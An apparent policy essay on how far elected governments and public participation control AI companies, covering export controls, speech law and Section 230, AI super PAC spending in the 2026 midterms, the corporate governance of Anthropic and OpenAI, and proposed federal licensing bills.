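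Of the federal rules that technology companies face, export controls are the most similar to those for weapons. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. A rule that took effect in November 2026 extends this requirement to chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These rules apply mainly to data centre owners and chip makers such as Nvidia. In January 2025, the Commerce Department also issued a rule requiring licences to export the most advanced AI models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

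### Speech, ownership and other people's posts

The American Constitution limits what legislatures can do to platforms. In 2021 Florida and Texas restricted large platforms' freedom to remove or demote posts, because their legislators believed the platforms were silencing conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis. But the majority wrote that a platform that selects and arranges posts is expressing itself, much as a newspaper editor does. A state can't interfere with those choices just to get what it considers a better balance of opinions.

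This rule would create legal problems in the United States for Aytac's citizen boards, which could veto a platform's ranking algorithm. But it also protects users, because it stops a governor from ordering Facebook to promote his allies. The majority did not decide whether the rule covers feeds that respond only to what each user clicks on, and some of the most popular feeds may work largely that way.

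Congress has more freedom to decide who owns a platform. In April 2024 it gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business. Otherwise, other companies would have to stop distributing and hosting TikTok in the United States. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), all nine justices upheld the law. They accepted that it affected speech but thought Congress had a good reason unrelated to anyone's opinions, which was to keep the data of 170 million American users from a foreign adversary. They stressed that the ruling was narrow, so it gives little support to a law that would force Meta to sell Instagram because legislators disliked its influence.

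Trump then suspended enforcement of the law on his first day in office and kept extending the pause. A group of investors that included Oracle took over most of the American business in January 2026, a year late. For that year, a law that Congress had passed and the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld had almost no effect because the president chose not to enforce it.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects platforms, but Congress passed it in 1996 and could repeal it. It generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. If someone lies about you on Facebook, you can sue that person but not Facebook. Without some protection like this, a platform would have good reason to delete anything that might lead to a lawsuit. But people harmed by a platform's own decisions have often lost in court because the harm also involved a user's post.

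Some lawyers now get around Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed apps that harmed a young woman, and awarded her $6 million. Section 230 probably doesn't protect chatbot companies, since their own models write the answers, but courts have barely begun to decide such cases. One judge let a mother sue Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to its chatbot, killed himself. The parties settled in January 2026, so the case set no precedent on who is responsible. The EU is making such claims easier. From 9 December 2026, its member countries must hold companies liable for defects in software, including AI, as they do for other products.

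These limits have no real equivalent in the law on weapons and buildings. No company has a constitutional right to export missiles, so Congress can ban all missile exports and allow exceptions by licence. Landowners do have property rights, but since *Euclid* courts have upheld zoning rules whose reasons are "fairly debatable". The government usually has to show that a law restricting speech serves an important purpose without burdening much more speech than necessary, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that require a licence to speak. A defence contractor can escape liability for a design that the government approved, while Section 230 protects platforms from liability without requiring any such approval.

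### Why hasn't Congress done more?

In October 2026, 66% of Americans said they wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less (Navigator Research, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Among Democrats, 74% wanted more regulation, as did 61% of Republicans. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI development was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

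Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the largest majority, with 86% supporting independent safety standards for AI companies. As Austin notes, the question added "even if it slows down AI development", which makes the result more impressive than if no drawback had been mentioned. But slower development isn't much of a drawback to someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast. A question that mentioned higher prices or an advantage for China would have been a harder test.

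Wording may also explain a strange result in a *Wall Street Journal* poll that Austin cites. In the poll, 57% favoured immediate federal regulation, while 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that the government could put safeguards in place. A pause is more drastic, so one would expect it to have less support, but the mention of data centres and safeguards probably attracted some people.

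People agree less about who should regulate. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry. Congress could satisfy both preferences with an agency that relied on outside experts, but the polls give little guidance on what the agency should forbid.

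A legislator can also ignore a popular idea if few people vote on it. Navigator Research found that AI still came behind inflation and the economy. In an exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #85* that more voters said the same of government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. A voter who wants both AI rules and lower prices has only one vote, and may well choose a candidate based on prices.

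Even a majority in both houses of Congress may be unable to pass a law. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto whatever passes. Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears that China would get ahead. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI, but they can't vote against him in a midterm. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reports that Democrats won both houses. They can hold hearings and write bills from January 2027, but most of those bills will need some Republican votes to pass the Senate, and many more to override a veto from Trump.

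### What the industry's money bought

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on these elections through super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. These groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker quoted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

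Two networks with opposite aims provided most of the money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections, and that Amodei himself gave Public First $1 million.

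The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so if Leading the Future wanted to scare legislators away from the subject, its spending achieved very little.

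Leading the Future did no better in November, when it lost all three of the competitive general election races it entered. One was South Carolina's Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". The Democrats whom Public First supported won, but most of its Republicans lost. Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaigned against candidates, and all their general election targets lost. Gage warns that the effect of these two groups' money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave, since most of their targets were Republicans and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The wave also makes it hard to tell how much Leading the Future's and Public First's spending affected their results.

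The results count against the simplest explanation for Congress's inaction, that the industry buys elections. It isn't clear that opponents of regulation had more to spend. According to a second tracker, which Gage uses, groups that favoured stronger rules spent $44.4 million of the $72.3 million total. Most of the public would welcome those groups' aims, but a company that helps to elect its future regulators deserves suspicion whichever side it is on, and Anthropic might get rules that suit its own interests.

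Campaign spending can also influence legislators without winning elections, if they expect it to win them. The AI groups copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that took credit when Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat in Ohio in 2024. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that much of Fairshake's leverage came from legislators' fear of it. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, but he won, which should make legislators less afraid of the next threat. Lobbying is harder to measure than campaign spending, but it may matter more. California and New York ended up with weaker AI laws than their legislatures had passed, without anyone having to lose an election.

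### Can Washington override the states?

Because there is so little federal law, opponents of regulation in the industry have concentrated on the states, and they want the federal government to preempt state AI laws. Amodei criticised a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules in 2025, and it failed when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

Trump tried another route that December. In an executive order, he told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. A president can't repeal a state law by himself, and an agency can override one only if Congress has given it the power. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has since opposed every such federal move on similar grounds, according to Broadband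 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The administration could still win in court if a state law conflicted with federal law or placed too great a burden on trade between states. The burden argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs in cramped pens, even though nearly all of that pork came from farms in other states. By the same reasoning, a state can probably set conditions for AI that companies offer to its residents, even if it is built elsewhere.

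In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise. Their draft would have written existing federal AI programmes into law and overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

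Preemption can be democratic. When California overrode its cities on housing, its elected legislature set its own rules for what people could build. A single federal standard would also spare AI companies from satisfying 50 states. The Senate's ten-year ban was different because it offered no standard to replace the state laws. Companies will accept a federal law mainly to get rid of state laws, but people who want strong rules won't give up the state laws for a weak federal one. Each side can usually find enough votes to block the other's bill.

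The 99–1 vote to let the states keep regulating AI is also evidence against the argument that Congress has considered AI and decided to leave it alone. It is the clearest vote senators have held on the question.

### How much control is that?

No public body has to authorise the release of a new AI model. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission about their most powerful models, and California requires them to publish their safety plans, but neither law requires approval. A homeowner who wants to add a storey, by contrast, needs permission first. Chip exports also face prior control, because the US Commerce Department can refuse them before they happen.

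Overseers differ more in what they can see. The Commission can demand a developer's documents and test a model itself. California mostly sees what companies choose to write about themselves, plus incident reports. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (Panagopoulou, 2025) described public oversight of AI development as minimal. That is less true in Europe now that the Commission can enforce the AI Act, and Illinois's audits may strengthen oversight in the United States from 2028.

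European officials can also stop a product quickly. Even before the AI Act, Italy's privacy regulator forced OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks in 2023. American officials generally have to persuade a judge, and the Google case took almost five years to reach a remedy. A court can act faster in an emergency, but somebody has to show that the company is probably breaking a law, and there is no such law for many risks from AI.

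Ordinary people have some ways to contest what a company does. Europeans can appeal when a platform removes their posts, and Americans can sue for an injury unless Section 230 bars the claim. But almost nobody outside government can enforce the rules on frontier AI. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek fines, so a resident who thinks a company has ignored its own safety plan can only ask him to act.

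Technology companies are therefore already under democratic control in many ways. Elected governments have forced the sale of TikTok's American business, fined Facebook $5 billion and decided which chips Nvidia may sell to China. The US government could do much more without any change to the Constitution. Democratic control is weakest over the decision that worries people most, whether to train and release a more powerful AI model. Europeans now have more legal power over that decision at OpenAI and Anthropic than Americans do, although both companies are American.

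## Can companies bring the public into their own decisions?

A company can give the public a say without a new law. Facebook once let its users vote on its rules, and its parent company, Meta, pays for an outside board that can overrule it on individual posts. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked samples of the public how their AI models should behave, and each has given a separate body the power to choose company directors. These schemes differ in who takes part and whether the company has to follow the result.

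### Facebook's three votes

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of service, and users protested that it was claiming permanent rights over their photos and messages. Mark Zuckerberg withdrew the change and promised users a role in writing the rules. From that April, any proposed change that drew more than 7,000 comments went to a vote of all users (Reason, 2012). The result bound Facebook only if 30% of active users took part.

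| Vote | Votes cast | Result | What Facebook did |
|--|--|--|--|
| April 2009 | About 640,000 | About 75% for the new terms | Waived the 30% rule and adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 87% for keeping the old policies | Adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 88% for keeping the old policies | Adopted the new ones, which abolished the votes |

The figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009), the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, and *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) by Schrage, then a Facebook vice president.

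Facebook honoured the one user vote that went its way and overrode the other two. Waiving the turnout threshold in 2009 required no concession, because users had backed Facebook's own draft. The company said then that it would lower the threshold, according to IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, but in 2012 it was still 30% of users. By December that meant more than 300 million people, over twice as many as had voted in the American presidential election a month earlier.

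Facebook had a fair point about turnout. Fewer than one user in a thousand voted, and those who did were probably angrier than the rest, like the neighbours who turn up at housing hearings. Letting them decide for a billion people would have been hard to defend as democracy. Facebook could have solved this by putting the question to a random sample of users, but it stopped holding votes instead. Researchers had warned in 2009 that the votes were "democracy theatre", meant to fend off criticism.

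The comments had more effect than the votes. Schrage reported that the comments had led Facebook to clarify its policies, for example on sharing data with companies it owned.

### A court that Meta pays for

Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals about posts the company has removed or left up. It began taking cases in October 2020. Its members include judges, journalists and human rights lawyers. The company picked four co-chairs and then chose the other early members with them. It put $130 million into a trust to pay for the board, so that it couldn't cut off the money after an unwelcome ruling.

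Meta has promised to carry out its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. Those rulings constrain Meta more than the non-binding appeals under Europe's Digital Services Act. But the board can take very few cases. In 2021, users sent it more than a million appeals, and it published 20 decisions, 14 of them against Meta.

The Oversight Board has much less power over policy, since Meta only has to reply to its recommendations. It can still press the company to change a decision, as it did in its best-known case. Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. That May the board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules contained no indefinite penalty, and it gave the company six months to choose a proper one. Facebook chose two years. In January 2025, Meta announced the end of its American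 fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board couldn't block either change, and in April it criticised Meta for announcing them hastily.

The board works like a court, which is useful to someone who has lost an account by mistake. But courts in a democracy mostly apply laws that elected legislatures wrote, while the board starts from rules that Meta wrote and can rewrite. The board also weighs those rules against international human rights standards, but it cannot replace the rules with better ones.

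### Asking a thousand people how an AI should behave

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, invited about 1,000 Americans to write principles for an AI model. The sample reflected the population's age, gender, income and geography. Participants could propose principles and vote on other people's. The researchers turned the principles with broad support into a "public constitution", trained a model on it, and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI.

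Abiri recounts that about half of the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions than the model trained on Anthropic's, and did as well on language and reasoning tasks.

Abiri stresses that two lists that overlap by half also differ by half. This may overstate the disagreement, because lists can differ without conflicting if one covers a subject that the other leaves out. The test results matter more, since they are evidence against the fear that amateurs would spoil the product.

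Anthropic hadn't promised to use the result. In 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The much longer constitution of January 2026 doesn't mention the experiment, and Abiri concludes that the company's product staff ignored what its researchers had shown.

At about the same time, in May 2023, OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. One winner used AI to run small-group discussions by video, and another had a chatbot interview people about the values behind their opinions. OpenAI said from the start that the results wouldn't bind it, at least for now.

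That June the Collective Intelligence Project also asked the public which AI risks deserved priority. Participants chose between pairs of statements and could add their own. The Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes OpenAI as a "committed audience" for the exercise, so the company had agreed only to listen.

The largest step was OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of sensitive prompts. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time and disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

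The 80% figure may overstate how well OpenAI's Spec matches the public's views. The ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so it may have applied the Spec in ways people would like. Participants judged only answers that OpenAI had chosen, not the Spec itself.

OpenAI's researchers, partly using AI, then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant. Changes were also less likely to be adopted for rules that ranked higher in the Spec's order of priority, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override all the others.

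Some of the company's reasons for keeping the decision were good. A person rating a single political answer can't see whether the same rule would let someone manipulate millions of voters. But participants ranked the answers without debating them, and discussion could have brought up that risk. They also wrote their own criteria for good answers, but OpenAI notes in a later analysis that only the writer rated each one. The survey can show what many individuals preferred but not what they would have agreed on after hearing one another, as jurors do.

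In 2026 Anthropic tried a less formal approach. It asked the public for "their hardest questions about AI" and promised to show its work as it addressed them. This is not accountability in Bovens's sense, because no outside body judges the answers. None of the AI projects goes beyond level 1, consultation, on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, even when the companies use the results.

### Who can hold a company to its mission?

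Anthropic and OpenAI also say that their structure commits them to the public good. Both are public benefit corporations. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the company must therefore balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

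Under Delaware law, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue over a failure to strike that balance. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A translator who has lost most of her work is among the people the company affects, but she can't sue on this ground unless she and her fellow plaintiffs own enough stock. Even a shareholder would probably lose, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal stake in it, so long as a person of sound judgement could have approved it.

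Anthropic added a second safeguard, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes as five people with no financial interest in the company. When the trust began in 2023, it could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, with a planned rise to three (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). It now chooses four of seven. In October 2026, one trustee seat was empty and the other four were held by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

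Such trustees may well put the public interest above profit, but the public can't choose or dismiss them. Anthropic's founders helped to pick the first trustees, and trustees now elect their own successors. Their power is also indirect. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. According to a LessWrong forum post by loops (2026), *Anthropic's corporate structure*, Anthropic must give the trust advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. But the agreement that governs the trust wasn't public when that post appeared in early October.

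When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its seven founders together held a single special share with 50.1% of the general vote. According to the filing, ordinary buyers "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is a check on investors and on any one founder, but a much weaker check on the company's insiders as a group.

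In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI used its formal powers to dismiss Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. After staff revolted and investors applied pressure, he returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An outside review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about safety.

Since October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has owned 26% of the business and been able to appoint and remove all of its directors. Altman or a person he designates normally decides whether to release a model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's prospectus is vaguer, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen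 no explicit requirement in it to leave release decisions to the board.

The foundation's weak point is that many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, said of them that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, which should help.

But the foundation has a link to voters through state attorneys general, who supervise charities. In a written agreement with OpenAI, California's elected attorney general secured the committee's power to halt releases. The original design of Anthropic's trust has no such link and lets the company and groups of long-standing shareholders enforce its terms.

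*Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque's 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, compares these two companies with Google, an ordinary for-profit corporation. She finds that all three claim to serve humanity but put their financial interests first when the two conflict, because training and running AI costs so much that they depend on investors. Anthropic's costly refusal to drop its two limits for the Pentagon is some evidence against so broad a conclusion, though it may have won the company customers. Three companies are too few to show that corporate structure makes no difference, but they do show that a company with a mission in its charter still needs money.

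### What German workers do with board seats

For decades, Germany has given board seats to employees, a group outside the boardroom that the law can easily identify. In companies with more than 500 workers, employees generally elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. In those with more than 2,000, they elect half, though the chair, whom the shareholders can choose, breaks ties.

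Critics have long predicted that giving workers board seats would deter investors, because workers could use the seats to claim the returns on a new factory. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested this prediction in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). Until August 1994, even small German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats. A reform then exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 workers but not existing ones, so the researchers could compare companies founded shortly before and after the change.

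The companies with worker directors had more capital than those without them, and they outsourced less. The seats had no clear effect on profits, and workers did not use them to win a larger share of the company's gains as pay. One possible explanation is that regular contact on the board makes both sides more willing to invest for the long term.

The study makes it harder to argue that any outside voice on a board will ruin a business. It is weaker evidence that seats for the public would change what an AI company does, because the firms were small, workers held only a minority of board seats, and the research didn't cover customers or neighbours.

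Workers' interests may also differ from the public's. At OpenAI in 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them expected to sell shares soon at a high price. Employees had no seats on the board, but they helped defeat it, even though its job was to put the mission ahead of profit.

### Advice or authority?

Asked of these schemes, the four questions give the following answers:

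| Scheme | Who authorises the activity? | What can the outsiders see? | When can they stop it? | Who can contest the result? |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Facebook's votes | Facebook, unless 30% of users voted | The proposed rules | Before they took effect, in theory | Users, by commenting |
| Oversight Board | Meta | The post, and Meta's answers to questions | Usually after Meta has acted, one post at a time | Users whose cases the board selects |
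| AI companies' surveys | The company | Sample answers or draft principles | Never | Nobody |
| Anthropic's trust | Managers, under a board the trust mostly elects | What the company tells it, with notice of some actions | Indirectly, by replacing directors | The company and some shareholders |
| OpenAI's foundation | Altman or his designate, subject to the safety committee | The company's safety work | Before a release | State attorneys general |
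| German worker seats | The managers, under a board with worker members | The papers all directors receive | When enough other directors agree | Workers, at the next board election |

German workers are the only group here who can vote their representatives out, and a statute gives them that right. This fits Abiri's view that AI suffers from a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to decide the principles AI systems follow. A company can't fill the gap by publishing its reasoning or surveying people, because it still decides whom to ask, what to ask them and whether to act on the answers.

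A company that consults the public also decides where the answers apply. Anthropic's 2026 constitution covers its general-access models, and the company told *Time* magazine that it wouldn't necessarily use the same text to train the models it supplies to the American military. So even if the public had written the whole constitution, it might not have applied to the uses that worry many people most.

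Defenders of these projects can reply that somebody has to decide how a model behaves today, and Congress isn't doing it. A company that asks 1,000 people will probably notice problems that its staff in San Francisco missed. It also tests methods that a legislature could later adopt. Abiri himself says the 2023 experiment proved that the public can help write an AI's principles.

This is a good defence of the surveys as advice, but advice gives people no protection against a company that changes its mind. Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI in 2024, and in January 2026 the company announced personalised advertisements. Facebook's users likewise lost their vote through a policy change they had voted against.

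In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), Abiri proposes taking the choice away from companies. Citizens would draft a constitution through assemblies, hearings and online consultation, and the law would require or strongly encourage developers to train every frontier model used in the jurisdiction on it. Special AI courts would help to apply it. He calls this a thought experiment, and it assumes that training on written principles works as developers hope. If it doesn't, a model could behave differently from what the public's constitution says. The proposal also needs a legislature to act first, as Aytac's citizen boards do.

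OpenAI's agreement with California is a more modest way to make a company's promise last. The company accepted the terms when it needed the attorney general not to oppose its restructuring, which gave the state bargaining power. While nobody to whom Facebook owed its promise of a vote could enforce it, OpenAI made its promise about the safety committee to an elected official, who can demand an explanation if the company breaks it.

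## Which of these controls fail to reach software, and could they be rebuilt?

OpenAI's promise to California's attorney general binds one company. Governments that buy weapons or regulate building control whole industries, and most of their powers are stronger than the ones they have over AI:

| | Defence contractors | Builders | AI developers |
|--|--|--|--|
| Who authorises the activity? | Congress, by funding each weapon, and the State Department, by licensing exports | A council through its code, then an official or board | The company, though the EU requires notice of the largest models |
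| What can overseers see? | Designs and tests, but often poor cost data | The plans, and later the building | In the EU, documents and the model on request; in the US, mostly what companies disclose |
| When can they stop it? | Before an export, and in any budget year | Before work starts, but rarely afterwards | Quickly in the EU; in the US, usually after a court case |
| Who can contest the result? | Losing bidders and whistleblowers | The applicant and neighbours | Some users and injured people, but mainly public officials |

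Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, would be suspicious of any claim that these gaps are inevitable. Uber said it didn't employ drivers, and Airbnb said it wasn't a hotel. *Democracy should have the keys* (Kornbluh, 2026) calls this habit of claiming to be too new for old rules "tech exceptionalism". Kornbluh is partly right, since some of the gaps exist only because Congress hasn't passed a law. But the older controls also depend on conditions that AI developers don't meet. The government is a defence contractor's main customer, a building stays on one site, weapons and buildings take years to make, and inspectors know what to look for.

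### A customer the company can afford to lose

The US government supplied 73% of Lockheed Martin's $71 billion in sales in 2024, according to the company's annual report. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most about $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026, the month of Hegseth's ultimatum. Other agencies and contractors also used Claude, so the government's full share was larger. Still, Anthropic could keep growing without the Pentagon's business, which Lockheed could hardly survive losing.

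This change began before chatbots. FitzGerald and Parziale observed in *As technology goes democratic, nations lose military control* (2017) that developers now pay more attention to hundreds of millions of ordinary users than to the few in governments and armies. Hegseth's orders threatened Anthropic with billions of dollars in losses largely because they frightened its private customers, and Judge Lin ruled that the ban on all business with the company was unlawful. The government's lawful power as a customer is much smaller than those threatened losses suggest.

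The federal government can still attach conditions to what it buys. In 1985 it bought about 5,000 Ford Tempos with airbags, when few cars had them, and this helped prove that airbags worked. But they became standard only after Congress required them in a 1991 law. For AI, agencies could refuse to buy any model that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre hadn't assessed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a requirement would work only as far as the centre has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. A developer could also avoid the tests by giving up its federal sales.

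A president can use purchasing conditions for political ends as easily as for public safety. In July 2025 Trump told agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's idea of ideological neutrality. Congress would have to write the conditions itself to prevent this.

Public ownership would give the government far more leverage than it could get as a customer. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that a 2025 Senate bill leaves even nationalisation open as a way of managing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But the Constitution requires fair payment, and Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, says Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares. Buying this one company could therefore cost more than the $1.15 trillion defence bill that the House passed in July.

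Ownership also wouldn't guarantee that voters learned anything. In 1946 Congress gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the country's nuclear weapons material and the plants that made it, and set up a joint committee to oversee the commission. In the 1950s the commission assured people living downwind of its Nevada bomb tests that they were in no danger. Congress apologised and offered them compensation only in 1990.

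### A product without a site

Someone who wants to build apartments in Cambridge needs a permit from the city. An AI model is a set of files that its owner can copy to any suitable data centre, and users can't tell which one is running it. The product has no fixed location, so no town can grant or refuse it a permit.

Even a national government can struggle to keep a model out of its country. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT out for about four weeks in 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output of code fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians' use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose at the same time. The ban pushed OpenAI to change its privacy practices in order to return, but it was much less effective at stopping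 people who wanted to use ChatGPT.

Aircraft don't stay in one place either, and governments control them before they carry passengers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design by issuing a type certificate, and airlines can then use planes built to that design anywhere in the country. A licence for an AI model could work similarly. The companies that train the leading American models have offices, staff and bank accounts within the federal government's reach, so software's lack of a fixed site is much less of an obstacle for Congress than for Saline Township.

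By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three bills that would create something like this. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in who does the checking and how much the government decides in advance:

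| Bill | Who checks the models? | What is distinctive about it? |
|--|--|--|
| MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. |
| SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards, and the regulator can limit how fast their capabilities grow. |
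| FRONTIER Act, by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | It sets no binding federal safety standards. |

MONITOR is the closest to aircraft certification. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that asked developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to the original sponsors of FRONTIER in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). A company that wants to stay on good terms with the White House may treat such a request as an order. A statute would give the company written criteria and a decision it could challenge in court, though courts might be suspicious of a licence to release software, as they are of licences to speak.

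None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. In July, Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft that led to FRONTIER was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go further than licensing by permanently banning superintelligence and creating a cabinet-level department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

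SAFE was still a discussion draft in early December. Bills already introduced will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### Slower than the next release

Anthropic released four versions of its Claude Opus model between 22 May 2025 and 5 February 2026, an average of 86 days apart. Public decisions about weapons and buildings take far longer, and so do laws about AI:

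| What takes the time | How long |
|--|--|
| The next version of Claude Opus, in 2025–26 | About 12 weeks |
| A discretionary permit for a large apartment project in Los Angeles | 13 months (median) |
| Most of the SAFE AI Act's rules, from passage to taking effect | 18 months |
| The EU's AI Act, from first proposal to enforcement against general-purpose models | More than 5 years |
| A major American weapon, from start to first usable version | More than 12 years (average for those not yet delivered) |

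If a regulator took as long to review a model as Los Angeles takes to review an apartment block, the developer would have replaced the model four times before the review ended. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. But Anthropic, at its earlier pace, would release about six more versions before most of the act's other rules applied. That pace may be increasing. Kornbluh cites a finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI does more of the work.

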